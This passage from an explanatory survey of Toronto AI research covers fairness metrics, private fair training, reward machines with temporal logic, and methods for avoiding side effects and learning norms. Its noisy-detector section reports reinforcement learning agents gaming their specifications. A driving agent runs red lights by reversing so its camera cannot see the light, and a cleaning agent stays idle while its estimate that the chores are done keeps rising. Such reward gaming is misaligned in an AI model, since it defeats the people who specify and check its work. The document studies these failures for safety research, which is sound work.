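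Another reply is to learn the distance from human judgements. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) offers a weaker guarantee, that similar groups get similar treatment on average, because a limited sample of judgements cannot guarantee fairness for every pair. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, ask people whether person i is more similar to j or to k. Their algorithm uses the answers to learn how much each attribute should count. In their experiments, a rule that was fair under the learned distance was about as fair under the true one. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses networks of people in which similarity is known for only some pairs.

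These methods make the distance easier to estimate, but they assume a correct distance exists. If half the respondents think a gap in employment should count against a loan applicant and half do not, an algorithm can produce a compromise but can't show that the compromise is fair.

Language models add a second problem, because their outputs are also hard to compare. No formula compares two paragraphs of advice the way subtraction compares two approval probabilities. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) tests for bias by comparing a model's answers to paired prompts, and finds that the choice of similarity measure is critical. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) breaks long answers into separate claims before comparing them, because older measures often miss small differences in meaning. *Metric-Fair Prompting* (2025) instructs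 a model to give similar medical questions similar scores. This is much weaker than the linear program, because a model may not follow instructions.

### When group measures conflict

Group measures do not require a measure of how similar two people are, but they can conflict with each other. In work done outside Toronto, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model cannot satisfy both equalized odds and calibration except in special cases. Calibration requires a given risk score to correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group.

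Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. In both groups, a model flags 80% of those who will reoffend and 20% of those who will not, so its error rates are equal. In group A it flags 40 people correctly and 10 wrongly, so 80% of its flags are correct. In group B it flags 16 correctly and 16 wrongly, so only half are correct. Making flags equally reliable would require different error rates, unless the model made no mistakes or the groups reoffended at the same rate.

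Individual fairness does not require either kind of equality, so these theorems do not rule it out. But the same disagreement arises over which distance to use. If the distance is the difference in predicted risk, people with equal predicted risk get equal treatment, and more of group A may be flagged. Someone who believes that the difference in reoffending reflects unequal policing will want a distance that corrects for this. Individual fairness usefully makes this choice explicit, but the mathematics cannot determine which distance is right.

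### Training that is both private and fair

Nicolas Papernot's group has worked on making models both fair and differentially private, using group measures of fairness. In *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that balancing the groups before private training weakens the privacy guarantee they could prove, because one person's record can affect which other records stay in the data. For two groups, the guarantee weakened from ε to at least 2ε.

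Their method FairPATE adds a fairness check to PATE's noisy vote among teachers. It withholds any label that would push the gap between groups above a set limit. The check uses no extra privacy budget because it relies on labels that already contain noise. The final model also leaves some queries unanswered. In a test on face photographs with ε = 3, it answered 84% of queries when the limit was 5 percentage points and 89% when the limit was 10.

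The researchers want regulators to see such trade-offs and choose between them, which seems better than leaving the choice to engineers. But a refusal is also an outcome, so if the system refuses one group more often, the gap among the people it answers will understate the unfairness.

*Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (Yaghini, Menart and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Toronto and the French institute Inria, builds the fairness limit into training. At each step, its algorithm, RaCO-DP, counts the model's predictions for each group and adds noise to the counts. It uses the noisy counts to estimate the gap between groups and increases the penalty when the gap is too large. On photographs of celebrities, it reached 90% accuracy with a gap of 10 percentage points at ε = 1, while a non-private model reached 95% accuracy.

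Yaghini and colleagues conclude that the conflict between privacy and fairness may be smaller than people thought, whereas *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) calls it fundamental. Both views can be right, because exactly equal rates are generally impossible under differential privacy, but RaCO-DP requires only that the gap between rates stay below a limit. RaCO-DP still loses some accuracy on large networks.

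Training a model privately under individual fairness remains an open problem, even though differential privacy and individual fairness have the same mathematical form. RaCO-DP cannot do this because it works with average rates for groups, while individual fairness sets a separate limit for every pair of people.

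## Specifying tasks with reward machines and temporal logic

Developers use rewards to specify what a reinforcement learning agent should do, but an ordinary reward function is poorly suited to tasks with several steps. Sheila McIlraith's group at Toronto developed reward machines for such tasks. A reward machine is a short list of stages and events that a person can read and a learning algorithm can use.

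### Why the current state is not enough

The group's standard example is an office laid out as a grid. An agent moves one square at a time, picks up coffee when it steps on a coffee machine, and breaks any decoration it steps on. The environment's state is only the agent's position. The task is to fetch coffee and bring it to the office without breaking anything.

Two walks can end with the same step from the corridor into the office, even though the agent has visited the coffee machine in only one of them. Under the Markov assumption, the reward R(s, a, s′) for that step must be the same in both walks. If it is 1, the agent learns to go straight to the office without coffee. If it is 0, the agent has no reason to go there. Adding a reward at the coffee machine makes things worse, because the agent can keep collecting it by stepping on and off that square forever.

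Programmers usually solve this with a hidden variable in the reward code. *Formal Languages and Automata for Reward Function Specification and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (McIlraith, 2021) describes a patrol task in which a counter goes up as the agent visits A, B, C and D in order. The code computes the reward correctly, but the agent cannot see the counter, so the same step into D sometimes gives a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. McIlraith proposes showing the agent the structure of the reward function, since a person has to write that function anyway.

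### The coffee task as a reward machine

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018), in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method. Three of the four authors were at Toronto. The same team tidied the definition in a longer paper that a journal published in 2022 (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*). In that version, a simple reward machine consists of:

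- U, a finite set of machine states, including a start state u₀
- F, a set of terminal states, which end the episode
- P, a set of events, such as fetching coffee or breaking a decoration
- δᵤ(u, σ), the next machine state, given the current one and the set σ of events that have just occurred
- δᵣ(u, σ), the reward for that transition

A separate labelling function, L(s, a, s′), identifies which events occurred at each step. In the general version, the machine outputs a reward function instead of a number, so it can also, for example, penalise a robot for using too much force.

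The coffee task needs two states and an ending:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| u₀ | Fetches coffee, breaks nothing | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | Anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee fetched) | Breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| u₁ | Reaches the office, breaks nothing | End | 1 |
| u₁ | Anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The step into the office now earns 1 in u₁ and 0 in u₀. If the agent observes the pair (s, u) instead of the position s alone, the problem is an ordinary Markov decision process again, because the machine state u records everything about the past that affects the reward. After action a, the probability of moving from (s, u) to (s′, u′) is P(s′ | s, a) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and zero otherwise. An office with 100 squares has 200 such pairs, and any standard algorithm can learn to act on them.

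### Learning from steps in other stages

Q-learning is one such algorithm. It keeps an estimate Q(s, u, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in the pair (s, u) and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards what the agent has just experienced:

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)]

where α is the learning rate and the maximum is over the next action, a′.

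This works but wastes information. If the agent wanders into the office before fetching coffee, it earns nothing, but the table shows that the same step would have earned 1 in u₁. Q-learning for reward machines (QRM) therefore uses every real step to update the estimates for every machine state. If α is 0.5 and all estimates start at zero, the estimate for that step stays at 0 in u₀ and rises to 0.5 in u₁. The agent has therefore already learned part of the route to the office by the time it finds the coffee.

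QRM keeps separate estimates for each machine state. The 2022 version, called counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM), feeds the imagined steps to a single learner instead. The two are identical when the estimates are stored in a table. With neural networks, CRM is much easier to program but needs a larger network.

#### Why hierarchical methods can get stuck

Ordinary tabular Q-learning converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The proof also applies to QRM because imagined steps are as valid for learning as real ones. The machine state does not affect how the agent moves around the office, so a step recorded in u₀ would have the same probability in u₁, and the reward machine gives the correct reward for both.

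Hierarchical reinforcement learning, the main alternative, splits the task into subtasks such as "get coffee" and "go to the office", and trains a policy to finish each as quickly as possible. In McIlraith's example, the nearest coffee machine is 7 steps away but leaves the agent 18 steps from the office, while another is 10 steps away and 3 from the office. An agent trained hierarchically goes to the nearest machine and takes 25 steps, although the best route takes 13. With γ = 0.9, the discounted reward is about 0.08 for the long route and 0.28 for the short one. More training does not help, because the policy for getting coffee is already optimal for its subtask. QRM avoids the problem because its estimates in u₀ include the value of everything that follows in u₁.

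#### Automated reward shaping

An agent that earns nothing until it delivers the coffee may take a long time to find the reward. Reward shaping adds payments along the way. In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues proved that the best policies stay the same if the extra payment for each step has the form

γ Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

for some function Φ, called the potential. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute Φ from the machine alone. They treat each row of the table as an action that always succeeds and work out the value of each state. With γ = 0.9, u₁ is worth 1 and u₀ is worth 0.9. They then set Φ to minus these values, and to zero at the end.

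The resulting rewards look odd because the agent receives 0.9 for breaking a decoration before fetching coffee, but only 0.09 for each step in u₀ and 0.1 for each step in u₁. Breaking a decoration gives no overall advantage, because wandering in u₀ forever also has a discounted total of 0.09/(1 − 0.9) = 0.9. The modification adds exactly 0.9 to every policy's discounted total from the start, so the ranking of policies does not change. However, a correct reward can be hard to interpret once someone has modified it for training.

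### The experiments of 2018 and 2022

The 2018 paper compared QRM with ordinary Q-learning on the pairs (s, u) and with two hierarchical methods, one of which used the machine to discard useless subtasks. There were three test domains:

- **The office**, with four tasks and 50,000 training steps. QRM quickly learned to do all four optimally. The hierarchical methods settled on worse routes, and Q-learning had not found an optimal policy when the steps ran out.
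- **A grid modelled on the game Minecraft**, with ten tasks such as collecting wood and iron in any order and then using a factory to make a bridge. QRM again beat all the others within a million steps.
- **Water world**, a box of moving coloured balls that the agent has to touch in a given order. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the researchers replaced the tables with neural networks and lost the guarantee of convergence. QRM still did clearly better than the rest over two million steps.

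The savings are therefore large, but there is no single figure for them, because some of the rival methods never reached QRM's level.

The 2022 paper added a simulated running robot with six joints. In one task the robot had to run back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. CRM averaged 9 laps by the end of training, and a hierarchical method built from the reward machine averaged about 6. CRM learned to slow down before each turn, while the hierarchical method ran at full speed to the turning point and overshot. A standard deep learning method without either technique was no better than random after 30 million steps, more than three days of computation.

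In the other task, the robot had to run to a distant point past several markers. The hierarchical method did best, taking under 90 steps, because running as fast as possible to each marker is nearly the best plan for the whole course. CRM was unreliable because its imagined steps rarely earned a reward, since only the last marker gave one. Reward shaping helped CRM and Q-learning in the two grids but not in the continuous domains.

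Updating every machine state after each step also takes more computation:

| Domain | Standard method | CRM | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Minecraft, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water world, ten tasks | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |
| Running robot, laps | 7.7 hours | 6.4 hours | 5.2 hours |

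This tradeoff is probably worthwhile for a physical robot, because each step takes time and may damage something. It may not be worthwhile in a fast simulator with many tasks, unless the standard method fails completely.

### From temporal logic to machines

Drawing a machine by hand gets tedious as tasks grow. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is a formal language for statements about the order of events. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, mainly "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". McIlraith's examples include a household robot that must not vacuum while someone is asleep:

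always not (vacuum and sleeping)

The coffee task could be written as

(not broken) until (coffee and ((not broken) until office))

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) translate such formulas in two steps. They first use existing software to turn the formula into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a sequence of events and accepts or rejects it. They then attach a reward to the transitions that lead to acceptance. The same method works for regular expressions and several other languages, so one learning algorithm can work for all of them. In the worst case, the automaton grows double-exponentially with the formula's length n, roughly as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4 billion for n = 5. Camacho and colleagues report that the tools work well in practice.

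An agent rewarded only once its formula is confirmed would never earn its reward for "eventually coffee and then the office, and always nothing broken", because the "always" part can't be confirmed over an unlimited time. The similar "until" version above can be confirmed when the coffee is delivered. Another solution is to interpret formulas over finite sequences, which have a last step at which "always" can be confirmed.

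#### What a finite machine cannot express

Reward machines can handle any pattern of events that a regular expression can describe, including loops, alternatives and prohibitions. They cannot keep a count that has no upper limit. A machine can give a bonus after the tenth delivery by using one state per delivery, but it cannot reward each coffee delivery only while the agent has delivered at least as many letters as coffees, because the difference between the two counts can grow forever. Pushdown reward machines, a later extension, add a stack, which is a memory with no fixed size.

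LTL can express only some regular patterns. For example, no LTL formula can express that the agent has pressed a button an even number of times, but a reward machine with two states can track this. Reward machines can also give different rewards for different behaviour, while a formula is only true or false.

### Following formulas the agent has not seen

QRM learns a fixed list of tasks. *LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) teaches agents to follow new formulas without further training. After every step, a technique called progression rewrites the formula to contain only what remains to be done. "Eventually red, and after that eventually green" becomes "eventually green" once the agent reaches a red square. The agent earns 1 if the formula becomes true and −1 if it becomes false. The current formula is part of the agent's input, so it plays the same role as the machine state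 and makes the reward Markovian again.

LTL2Action uses a neural network to process the whole remaining formula, which helps the agent plan ahead. In one test, two rooms each contain a blue square, one also has a green square and the other a red one, and the doors lock behind the agent. LTL2Action learns to choose the right room, while an agent that considers only the next subgoal, blue, chooses the wrong one half the time.

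The researchers also pretrained the network that reads formulas in an environment with no physical world, where the agent simply picks which event to make true. The main tests used a 7 × 7 grid of letters that the agent had to visit or avoid. A score of 1 means that it always succeeded and −1 that it always broke a rule:

| Method | Formulas like those in training | Longer sequences | More tasks at once |
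|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action, pretrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Next subgoal only | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Whole formula without progression | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.35 |

The longer sequences were up to twice as deep as any in training, so 0.99 is impressive. The score in the last column is a reason for caution about using such an agent where mistakes could do serious harm. Running out of time scores 0, so a score of 0.64 means that the agent failed between 18% and 36% of the tasks, depending on how many failures came from breaking rules. This test had three sequences at once, while training had at most two. Apart from some preliminary experiments, the new formulas also used only events that the agent had already seen in training.

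*Generalizing LTL Instructions via Future Dependent Options* (2022) combines this with the hierarchical approach. It trains a policy for each subgoal but gives each policy information about the subgoals that come next. This addresses the cause of the bad coffee route.

### Learning the machine from experience

Sometimes the reward is known but the agent lacks the memory to earn it. In one example, pressing a button makes a cookie appear at random in one of two other rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. Its best action in the hallway depends on whether it has pressed the button and which rooms it has checked since. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), a collaboration between Toronto and universities in Chile and Canada, lets the agent learn a reward machine that serves as this memory.

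They first had to decide what makes a learned machine good. The smallest machine that predicts the reward correctly has one state and gives a reward of 1 when the agent eats a cookie, so it provides no memory. Finding the machine that allows the highest reward would require solving the whole problem again for every candidate. They instead chose the machine whose states best predict what the agent will observe next. For the cookie task, this machine has four states: no cookie, a cookie in an unknown room, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room.

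On three small domains of this kind, agents with learned machines did much better than three standard deep learning methods that used recurrent neural networks as memory. QRM loses its guarantee in these domains. If the agent finds a cookie in the green room, that step could not have happened while the cookie was in the blue room, so using it to update the estimates for "cookie in the blue room" introduces an error.

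The method still relies on a person to supply the events, such as "pressed the button". A learned reward machine may be readable, but it summarises what helped the agent predict its surroundings rather than what anybody wanted.

### When event detectors err

All the results so far assume that the labelling function is never wrong. A real robot has to detect events with cameras and other sensors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, studied what happens when it makes mistakes. In their simplest example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but cannot reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. They compared three ways of tracking the machine state:

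- **Trust the detector.** If the detector gives a square at least a 50% chance of holding gold, treat it as gold. The robot often dug at a nearby square rated at 60%, which was in fact pyrite, and went straight to the depot.
- **Update probabilities independently.** Digging once at a square rated at 30% gives a 30% chance of having gold. Digging there again raises the estimate to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, and ten times to 97%. The true chance is still 30%, because the square either holds gold or does not. The robot learned to dig repeatedly in one place.
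- **Predict the machine state directly.** A model looks at the whole history and estimates the machine state, so it can learn that repeated digs add no information. The robot dug at several different squares.

The same errors had more worrying results in other tasks. In a driving task, an agent that trusted its detector often ran a red light by reversing through the junction, which kept the light out of view of its forward-facing camera. In a cleaning task, an agent that updated probabilities independently often stayed in the hall without ever entering the kitchen, while its estimated probability that the chores were done kept rising.

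In all the domains, predicting the machine state directly worked almost as well as having perfect detectors. But the model needed 2,000 training episodes labelled with the true machine states, and it works only for the machine it was trained on. Training also used the true rewards, so somebody has to know what happened. Li and colleagues acknowledge that rare events are a particular problem, because there may be too few examples to learn from. The events that matter most for safety, such as hitting a pedestrian, are often rare.

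They also tried using GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to detect events in pictures of the driving task. It was nearly as accurate as a detector trained for the purpose. Using a general-purpose model makes detectors much easier to obtain, but it does not remove the error that comes from treating related mistakes as independent.

### Machines written by language models

Recent extensions try to automate the parts that people used to supply. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write the reward machines, and *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from a description in ordinary language and connects the events to camera images. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) learns the meaning of the words from limited data. One of its tasks is to reach a red triangle, then a green object, then a blue object that is not a triangle.

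Language models can also write reward code directly. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier systems of this type for treating a task as one piece, which makes the code complicated and often requires human feedback or a long search. Its method splits the task into short stages, much as a reward machine does.

Other work is about learning reward machines. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) covers both learning them and running them in noisy environments. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) aims to make every part of the machine learnable, which would remove the need for someone to define the events. But learned events may not correspond to anything a person has a name for, which would make the machine much harder to read.

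### How much safety a readable specification gives

A person can check the coffee task's table row by row, and a program can confirm that no path to the reward passes through a broken decoration. Nobody can do this with a neural network that has learned to score behaviour from human ratings. Checking is useful because specifications contain mistakes. In the coffee task, the machine enters u₁ when the agent fetches the coffee, and no event returns it to the previous state. A robot that could put the cup down would therefore still get the reward if it arrived without the coffee. This flaw is harmless in the office grid, which has no action for putting the cup down, but a careful reader would find it before anyone built the robot.

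A reader of the table is less likely to notice what is missing from it, such as a rule against knocking over a colleague. Toro Icarte and colleagues admit that reward machines do not generally solve the problem of rewards that omit something the designer cares about. A language model that writes the machine could make the same omissions, and someone who did not write the specification may be less likely to notice them.

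A correct specification does not guarantee correct behaviour either. Alechina and Logan state in *Lecture 2* that an optimal policy for a machine built from a temporal formula is sure to satisfy the formula if that is possible. This holds when actions have deterministic effects, but it can fail when outcomes are random and rewards are discounted. For example, the coffee robot can go past a vase in three moves or around it in five. If the direct route breaks the vase 10% of the time and the discount factor γ is 0.9, that route is worth 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73 and the safe one 0.66, so the optimal policy takes the direct route. If γ is 0.99, the values are 0.88 and 0.96, so the optimal policy takes the safe route. A reviewer could not see this from the machine alone, because γ is not part of it. An agent that uses neural networks may also fail to learn an optimal policy.

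The detectors are the hardest part to inspect. The rule "not while someone is sleeping" is easy to read, but the robot may rely on a camera and a neural network to detect sleep, and that network is as opaque as any other. Anyone certifying such a robot would have to measure the detector's errors separately, in the homes where the robot will work and with the policy it has learned. The reversing car shows that an agent can end up in the very situations its detector handles worst.

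## Agents that avoid side effects and respect social norms

Even a readable specification leaves out most of what people care about, so an agent can do harm while succeeding at its task. When the coffee robot breaks the vase, the damage is a side effect, which is a change that an agent causes but that its objective neither required nor ruled out.

Sheila McIlraith's group has looked for a general way to keep AI agents from causing negative side effects, since a rule against breaking vases, for example, would protect only vases. It started from a point that Dario Amodei and colleagues made in 2016, that agents don't need to avoid a side effect everyone likes. The group therefore treats a side effect as negative if it leaves other people or agents worse off, or less able to do what they want.

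### Rewarding an agent for what it leaves to others

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, turned this idea into a reward. The agent acts first and finishes its task, and then others use the same environment, like students who share a kitchen. Only the first agent learns. Its new reward is

r′ = α₁ r, if the step does not end the task

r′ = α₁ r + γ α₂ F(s′), if the step ends the task in state s′

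Here r is the original reward and γ is the discount factor. F(s′) measures how good the final state is for whoever comes next:

F(s′) = Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward that someone can expect from a state onward. The agent may not know who comes next or what they want, so it averages over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability P(V). α₁ and α₂, which the researchers call caring coefficients, set how much weight the agent gives to its own reward and to others' future reward.

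If one plan earns an agent 10 and leaves others 2, and another earns it 9 and leaves others 8, an ordinary agent picks the first. An agent with α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.5 and no discounting scores the first plan 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 11 and the second 9 + 0.5 × 8 = 13, so it picks the second, as it would for any α₂ above 1/6.

This reward encourages the agent to help others as well as avoid harming them. To remove the incentive to help, the researchers cap each V(s′) at V(s₀), the value before the agent started. If others could expect 5 at the start, the second plan's 8 counts only as 5, and the scores become 11 and 11.5. A third version uses the lowest V(s′) instead of the average, to guard against rare disasters.

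Because the agent receives the extra term only at the end, it may try never to finish if it expects a penalty. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen with the averaged version if there is no discounting, every step gives a negative reward, and finishing is always possible.

#### Kitchens, keys and a garden

The main test compared three agents in a simulated kitchen. One had an ordinary reward, one considered only its own possible future tasks in the kitchen, and one considered what others might want to do there.

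| Task | Ordinary reward | Considers its own future | Considers others' future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | Next agent cannot finish | 1 extra step, next agent unaffected | 1 extra step, next agent unaffected |
| Peanut | Next agent cannot finish | 1 extra step, next agent cannot finish | 2 extra steps, next agent unaffected |
| Salt | Next agent cannot finish | 1 extra step, next agent loses 1 | 1 extra step, next agent unaffected |
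| Cookies | Next agent unaffected | 1 extra step, next agent saves 2 | 1 extra step, next agent saves 2 |

In the salad task, either kind of foresight leads the agent to close the fridge. The peanut task is harder because the next cook has an allergy. An agent without an allergy wipes the kitchen down, which is enough for its own needs, while the considerate agent disinfects it. In the salt task, a tall agent that plans only for itself may put the salt on a shelf that a shorter agent struggles to reach.

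Another test used a workshop with a single key. With α₂ = 0, the first agent left without returning the key, so the second could not do its job. A small positive weight fixed this with little loss of reward. With larger weights, the first agent also carried materials for the second, and their average reward fell. This is expected, since a weight of 1 already maximises their total reward when there is no discounting.

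The weights can also differ between people. In one example, a garden lies on the shortest path to an exit, and its owner loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. The agent crosses the garden if the owner's weight is 0 and walks around it if the weight is 1. If the weight is 10, the agent takes a 50-point penalty to build a fence that keeps out one later visitor, because the 20 points this saves the owner now count as 200. The fence also forces that visitor to take a longer route.

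### Comparison with other impact measures

Researchers elsewhere had already proposed ways to discourage side effects. Relative reachability, from Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder for it to reach. It penalises breaking a vase, for example, because the agent can never again reach a state in which the vase is whole. Attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues, penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, which can even be random. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), by Krakovna and colleagues, instead rewards the agent for staying able to complete possible later tasks. The Toronto group built on this method, and the method's simplest form is a special case of the group's formula when there is no discounting.

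All three measures depend on the agent's own abilities, which explains the mistakes with the peanuts and the salt, but they don't require anyone to tell the agent who else exists or what they value. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner and colleagues also tested attainable utility in SafeLife, a much more complicated simulated world than the Toronto kitchen, and it worked well with just one automatically generated extra goal. They warn that the penalty may reduce performance on the main task, which could tempt developers to cut corners on safety. A considerate agent's extra steps create the same temptation.

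Each method also needs a point of comparison. The capped version of the Toronto reward uses the state before the agent started, so if milk spoils by itself while the agent cooks, the loss counts against the agent. Krakovna and colleagues used a more complicated comparison, which the Toronto group left for later work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) found that such penalties looked promising for some types of side effect but still had important unsolved problems.

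### Planning around other people's goals

Reinforcement learning agents learn by trial and error, while a planner starts with a description of what each action does and computes a sequence that reaches a goal. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, a 2022 paper from Toronto and Queen's University, defined three kinds of side effect for planners:

- A fact about the world changes although the goal did not require it.
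- Another agent can no longer reach a goal that it could have reached before.
- Another agent can still reach its goal, but not by the method it was going to use.

In one example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it touches on its way to a factory. Animals cannot cross oil, so the direct route cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. If it chooses them well, the beaver can reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a new path, and only the wood remains blocked.

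To find such a plan, the researchers rewrite the problem so that standard planning software can solve it:

1. The truck reaches the factory, and the planner saves a copy of the resulting state.
2. Starting from that copy, the planner tries to get the beaver to the tree. If it succeeds, it can tick off this goal for free. Otherwise it has to pay a penalty to tick it off.
3. It restores the copy and does the same for each remaining goal.
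4. The plan with the lowest total penalty blocks the fewest goals, or the least important ones if the goals have different weights.

Across 12 test problems, ordinary plans blocked ten goals, while plans built to protect goals blocked only one. Six of those ten came from three versions of the same problem, so the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Plans that changed as little as possible protected goals less reliably. In the truck problem, such a plan reduced the unrequested changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals. In another problem, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had not blocked.

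Goal protection slows planning. The truck problem took 0.5 seconds with ordinary planning and 38 seconds with goal protection. In a storage problem, adding two irrelevant copies of every object raised the total time from about 17 seconds to 102. The method protects only the goals on its list, and it can protect a vase only if the planner's description of the world distinguishes broken vases from whole ones.

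### Side effects on what people believe

An agent can harm people by leaving them with false beliefs, even if it leaves every object intact. *Epistemic Side Effects*, by McIlraith, Klassen and Alamdari, extends the considerate reward to such cases. It also covers ignorance, as when a robot moves objects and people no longer know where they are, and true beliefs that lead to harm or reveal something private.

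In a small mathematical change, the value of the final state becomes V(h, s′), where h is everything the person has observed. If a robot has moved the plates, the kitchen is worth more to someone who saw it move them than to someone who didn't and will look in the old cupboard.

The experiments used another simulated kitchen, in which the person cannot see the robot's actions or the inside of closed cupboards:

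- **Moved dishes.** A robot with an ordinary reward put everything it had used in the nearest cupboard, which cost a person looking for the dishes 7 extra steps. A person who checked only one cupboard never found them. The considerate robot spent 4 steps putting things back where they belonged.
- **A wet floor.** The robot's shortest path knocked over a warning sign, so the person assumed the floor was dry, slipped and lost 10 points. The considerate robot took a detour that cost it 2.
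- **Expired food.** An open cupboard revealed food that the person did not know was bad. The considerate robot closed the door, which saved the person 8 points.

A robot that took the person's reward into account but assumed they could see everything did no better than the ordinary robot in the last two cases. This is good evidence that the robot needs to account for the person's beliefs separately. But the researchers specified the person's possible behaviour by hand, and gave the person's reward about four times the weight of the robot's.

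The reward also penalises false beliefs only when they make outcomes worse, and would favour a false belief that led to a better outcome. In the food example, the robot protects the person by keeping them uninformed. A household robot that did this regularly would be hard to trust, even if it were usually right about the consequences. McIlraith and her co-authors suggest representing beliefs explicitly, so that a designer could penalise false ones directly. They also say researchers need clearer principles for when an agent should avoid affecting beliefs, since people accept some false ones, such as a child's belief in the tooth fairy.

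### Fairness that depends on the past

Considerate agents may also have to divide resources among several people over time. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) give the example of dividing 80,000 vaccine doses between two countries. Country A could receive 20,000 a month for two months and then country B could receive the same, or each could receive 10,000 a month for four months. Both schedules give each country 40,000 doses, but halfway through the first, A has 40,000 and B has none. The researchers therefore let a designer choose when to assess fairness: at the end, at regular intervals, after every step, or after certain events, such as each million doses.

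An agent that sees only the present cannot make such decisions well. Suppose one child has had three doughnuts and another has had one, and both are waiting for the next. Nash welfare, a common measure of fairness, multiplies people's benefits together. Alamdari and colleagues first add 1 to each count so that a count of zero does not make the product zero. Giving the doughnut to the first child scores 5 × 2 = 10, and giving it to the second scores 4 × 3 = 12. The children's histories justify treating them differently here, even if they are equally hungry and individual fairness might treat them alike.

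The agent therefore needs a memory of who got what, which plays the same role as the state of a reward machine. Like the reward machine methods, the group's algorithm, FairQCM, learns from imagined steps, in this case with different counts of who got what.

In a simulated shop with five customers, FairQCM shared doughnuts more fairly than the other learning methods, including a recurrent neural network that had to learn what to remember. It also did best in a lending simulation with four applicants in two groups, where the bank had to make a 10% profit and give each group a similar number of loans. The lending result is less convincing as a test of fairness because the score counts every loan as a benefit, even though members of one group started with a 50% chance of repaying and each default lowered their credit score.

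Counts can grow without limit, which a finite memory cannot handle. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) gives older events less weight, which keeps the memory bounded. For example, if a doughnut's weight falls by 10% at each step, a customer who receives one at each step never has a total above 10. The drawback is that old injustices also lose weight, since a doughnut from 50 steps ago would count for only about 0.005.

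### Learning to follow and enforce rules

An agent that follows social norms could avoid having to work out what everyone values. Some Latin American groups add ash to the pot when they cook maize, which helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, a serious disease. They usually explain the practice only as tradition, but following the rule protects them anyway. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, has studied how groups maintain such rules and how AI agents might learn them.

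*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), which Hadfield wrote with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and McKane Andrus, distinguishes important rules from "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. A dress code for funerals is an example. In the paper's model, groups with more silly rules do better if those rules impose no burden, because each rule gives members another chance to see whether the group enforces its rules.

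*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) tested a related idea with agents that had to learn everything from scratch. Hadfield was the only author at Toronto, and the others were at DeepMind and Berkeley. Eight agents at a time collected berries of 24 colours, with each berry worth 4 points. One colour was poisonous, but the poison took effect only after 100 steps, when it cut the value of each berry to 1 point.

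The agents could also punish each other. Punishing cost the punisher 20 points and the target 35. In some groups, eating the poisonous berry broke a taboo and visibly marked the eater. Anyone who punished a marked agent received 35 points, a net gain of 15. The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No taboo.** The agents never learned to avoid the poison, because the harm came too long after the meal.
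- **A taboo on the poisonous berry.** The agents first learned to punish offenders, and then learned to avoid the berry.
- **An extra taboo on a harmless berry.** The agents spent less time poisoned than with one taboo, and did not relapse into punishing innocent agents, as some groups with one taboo did.

Two taboos probably help because they produce more violations early in training, which gives agents more practice at recognising and punishing them. The gain in the group's total reward appeared only in the middle of training, because enforcing a pointless rule also reduces reward. The benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, but it did not rise steadily with difficulty.

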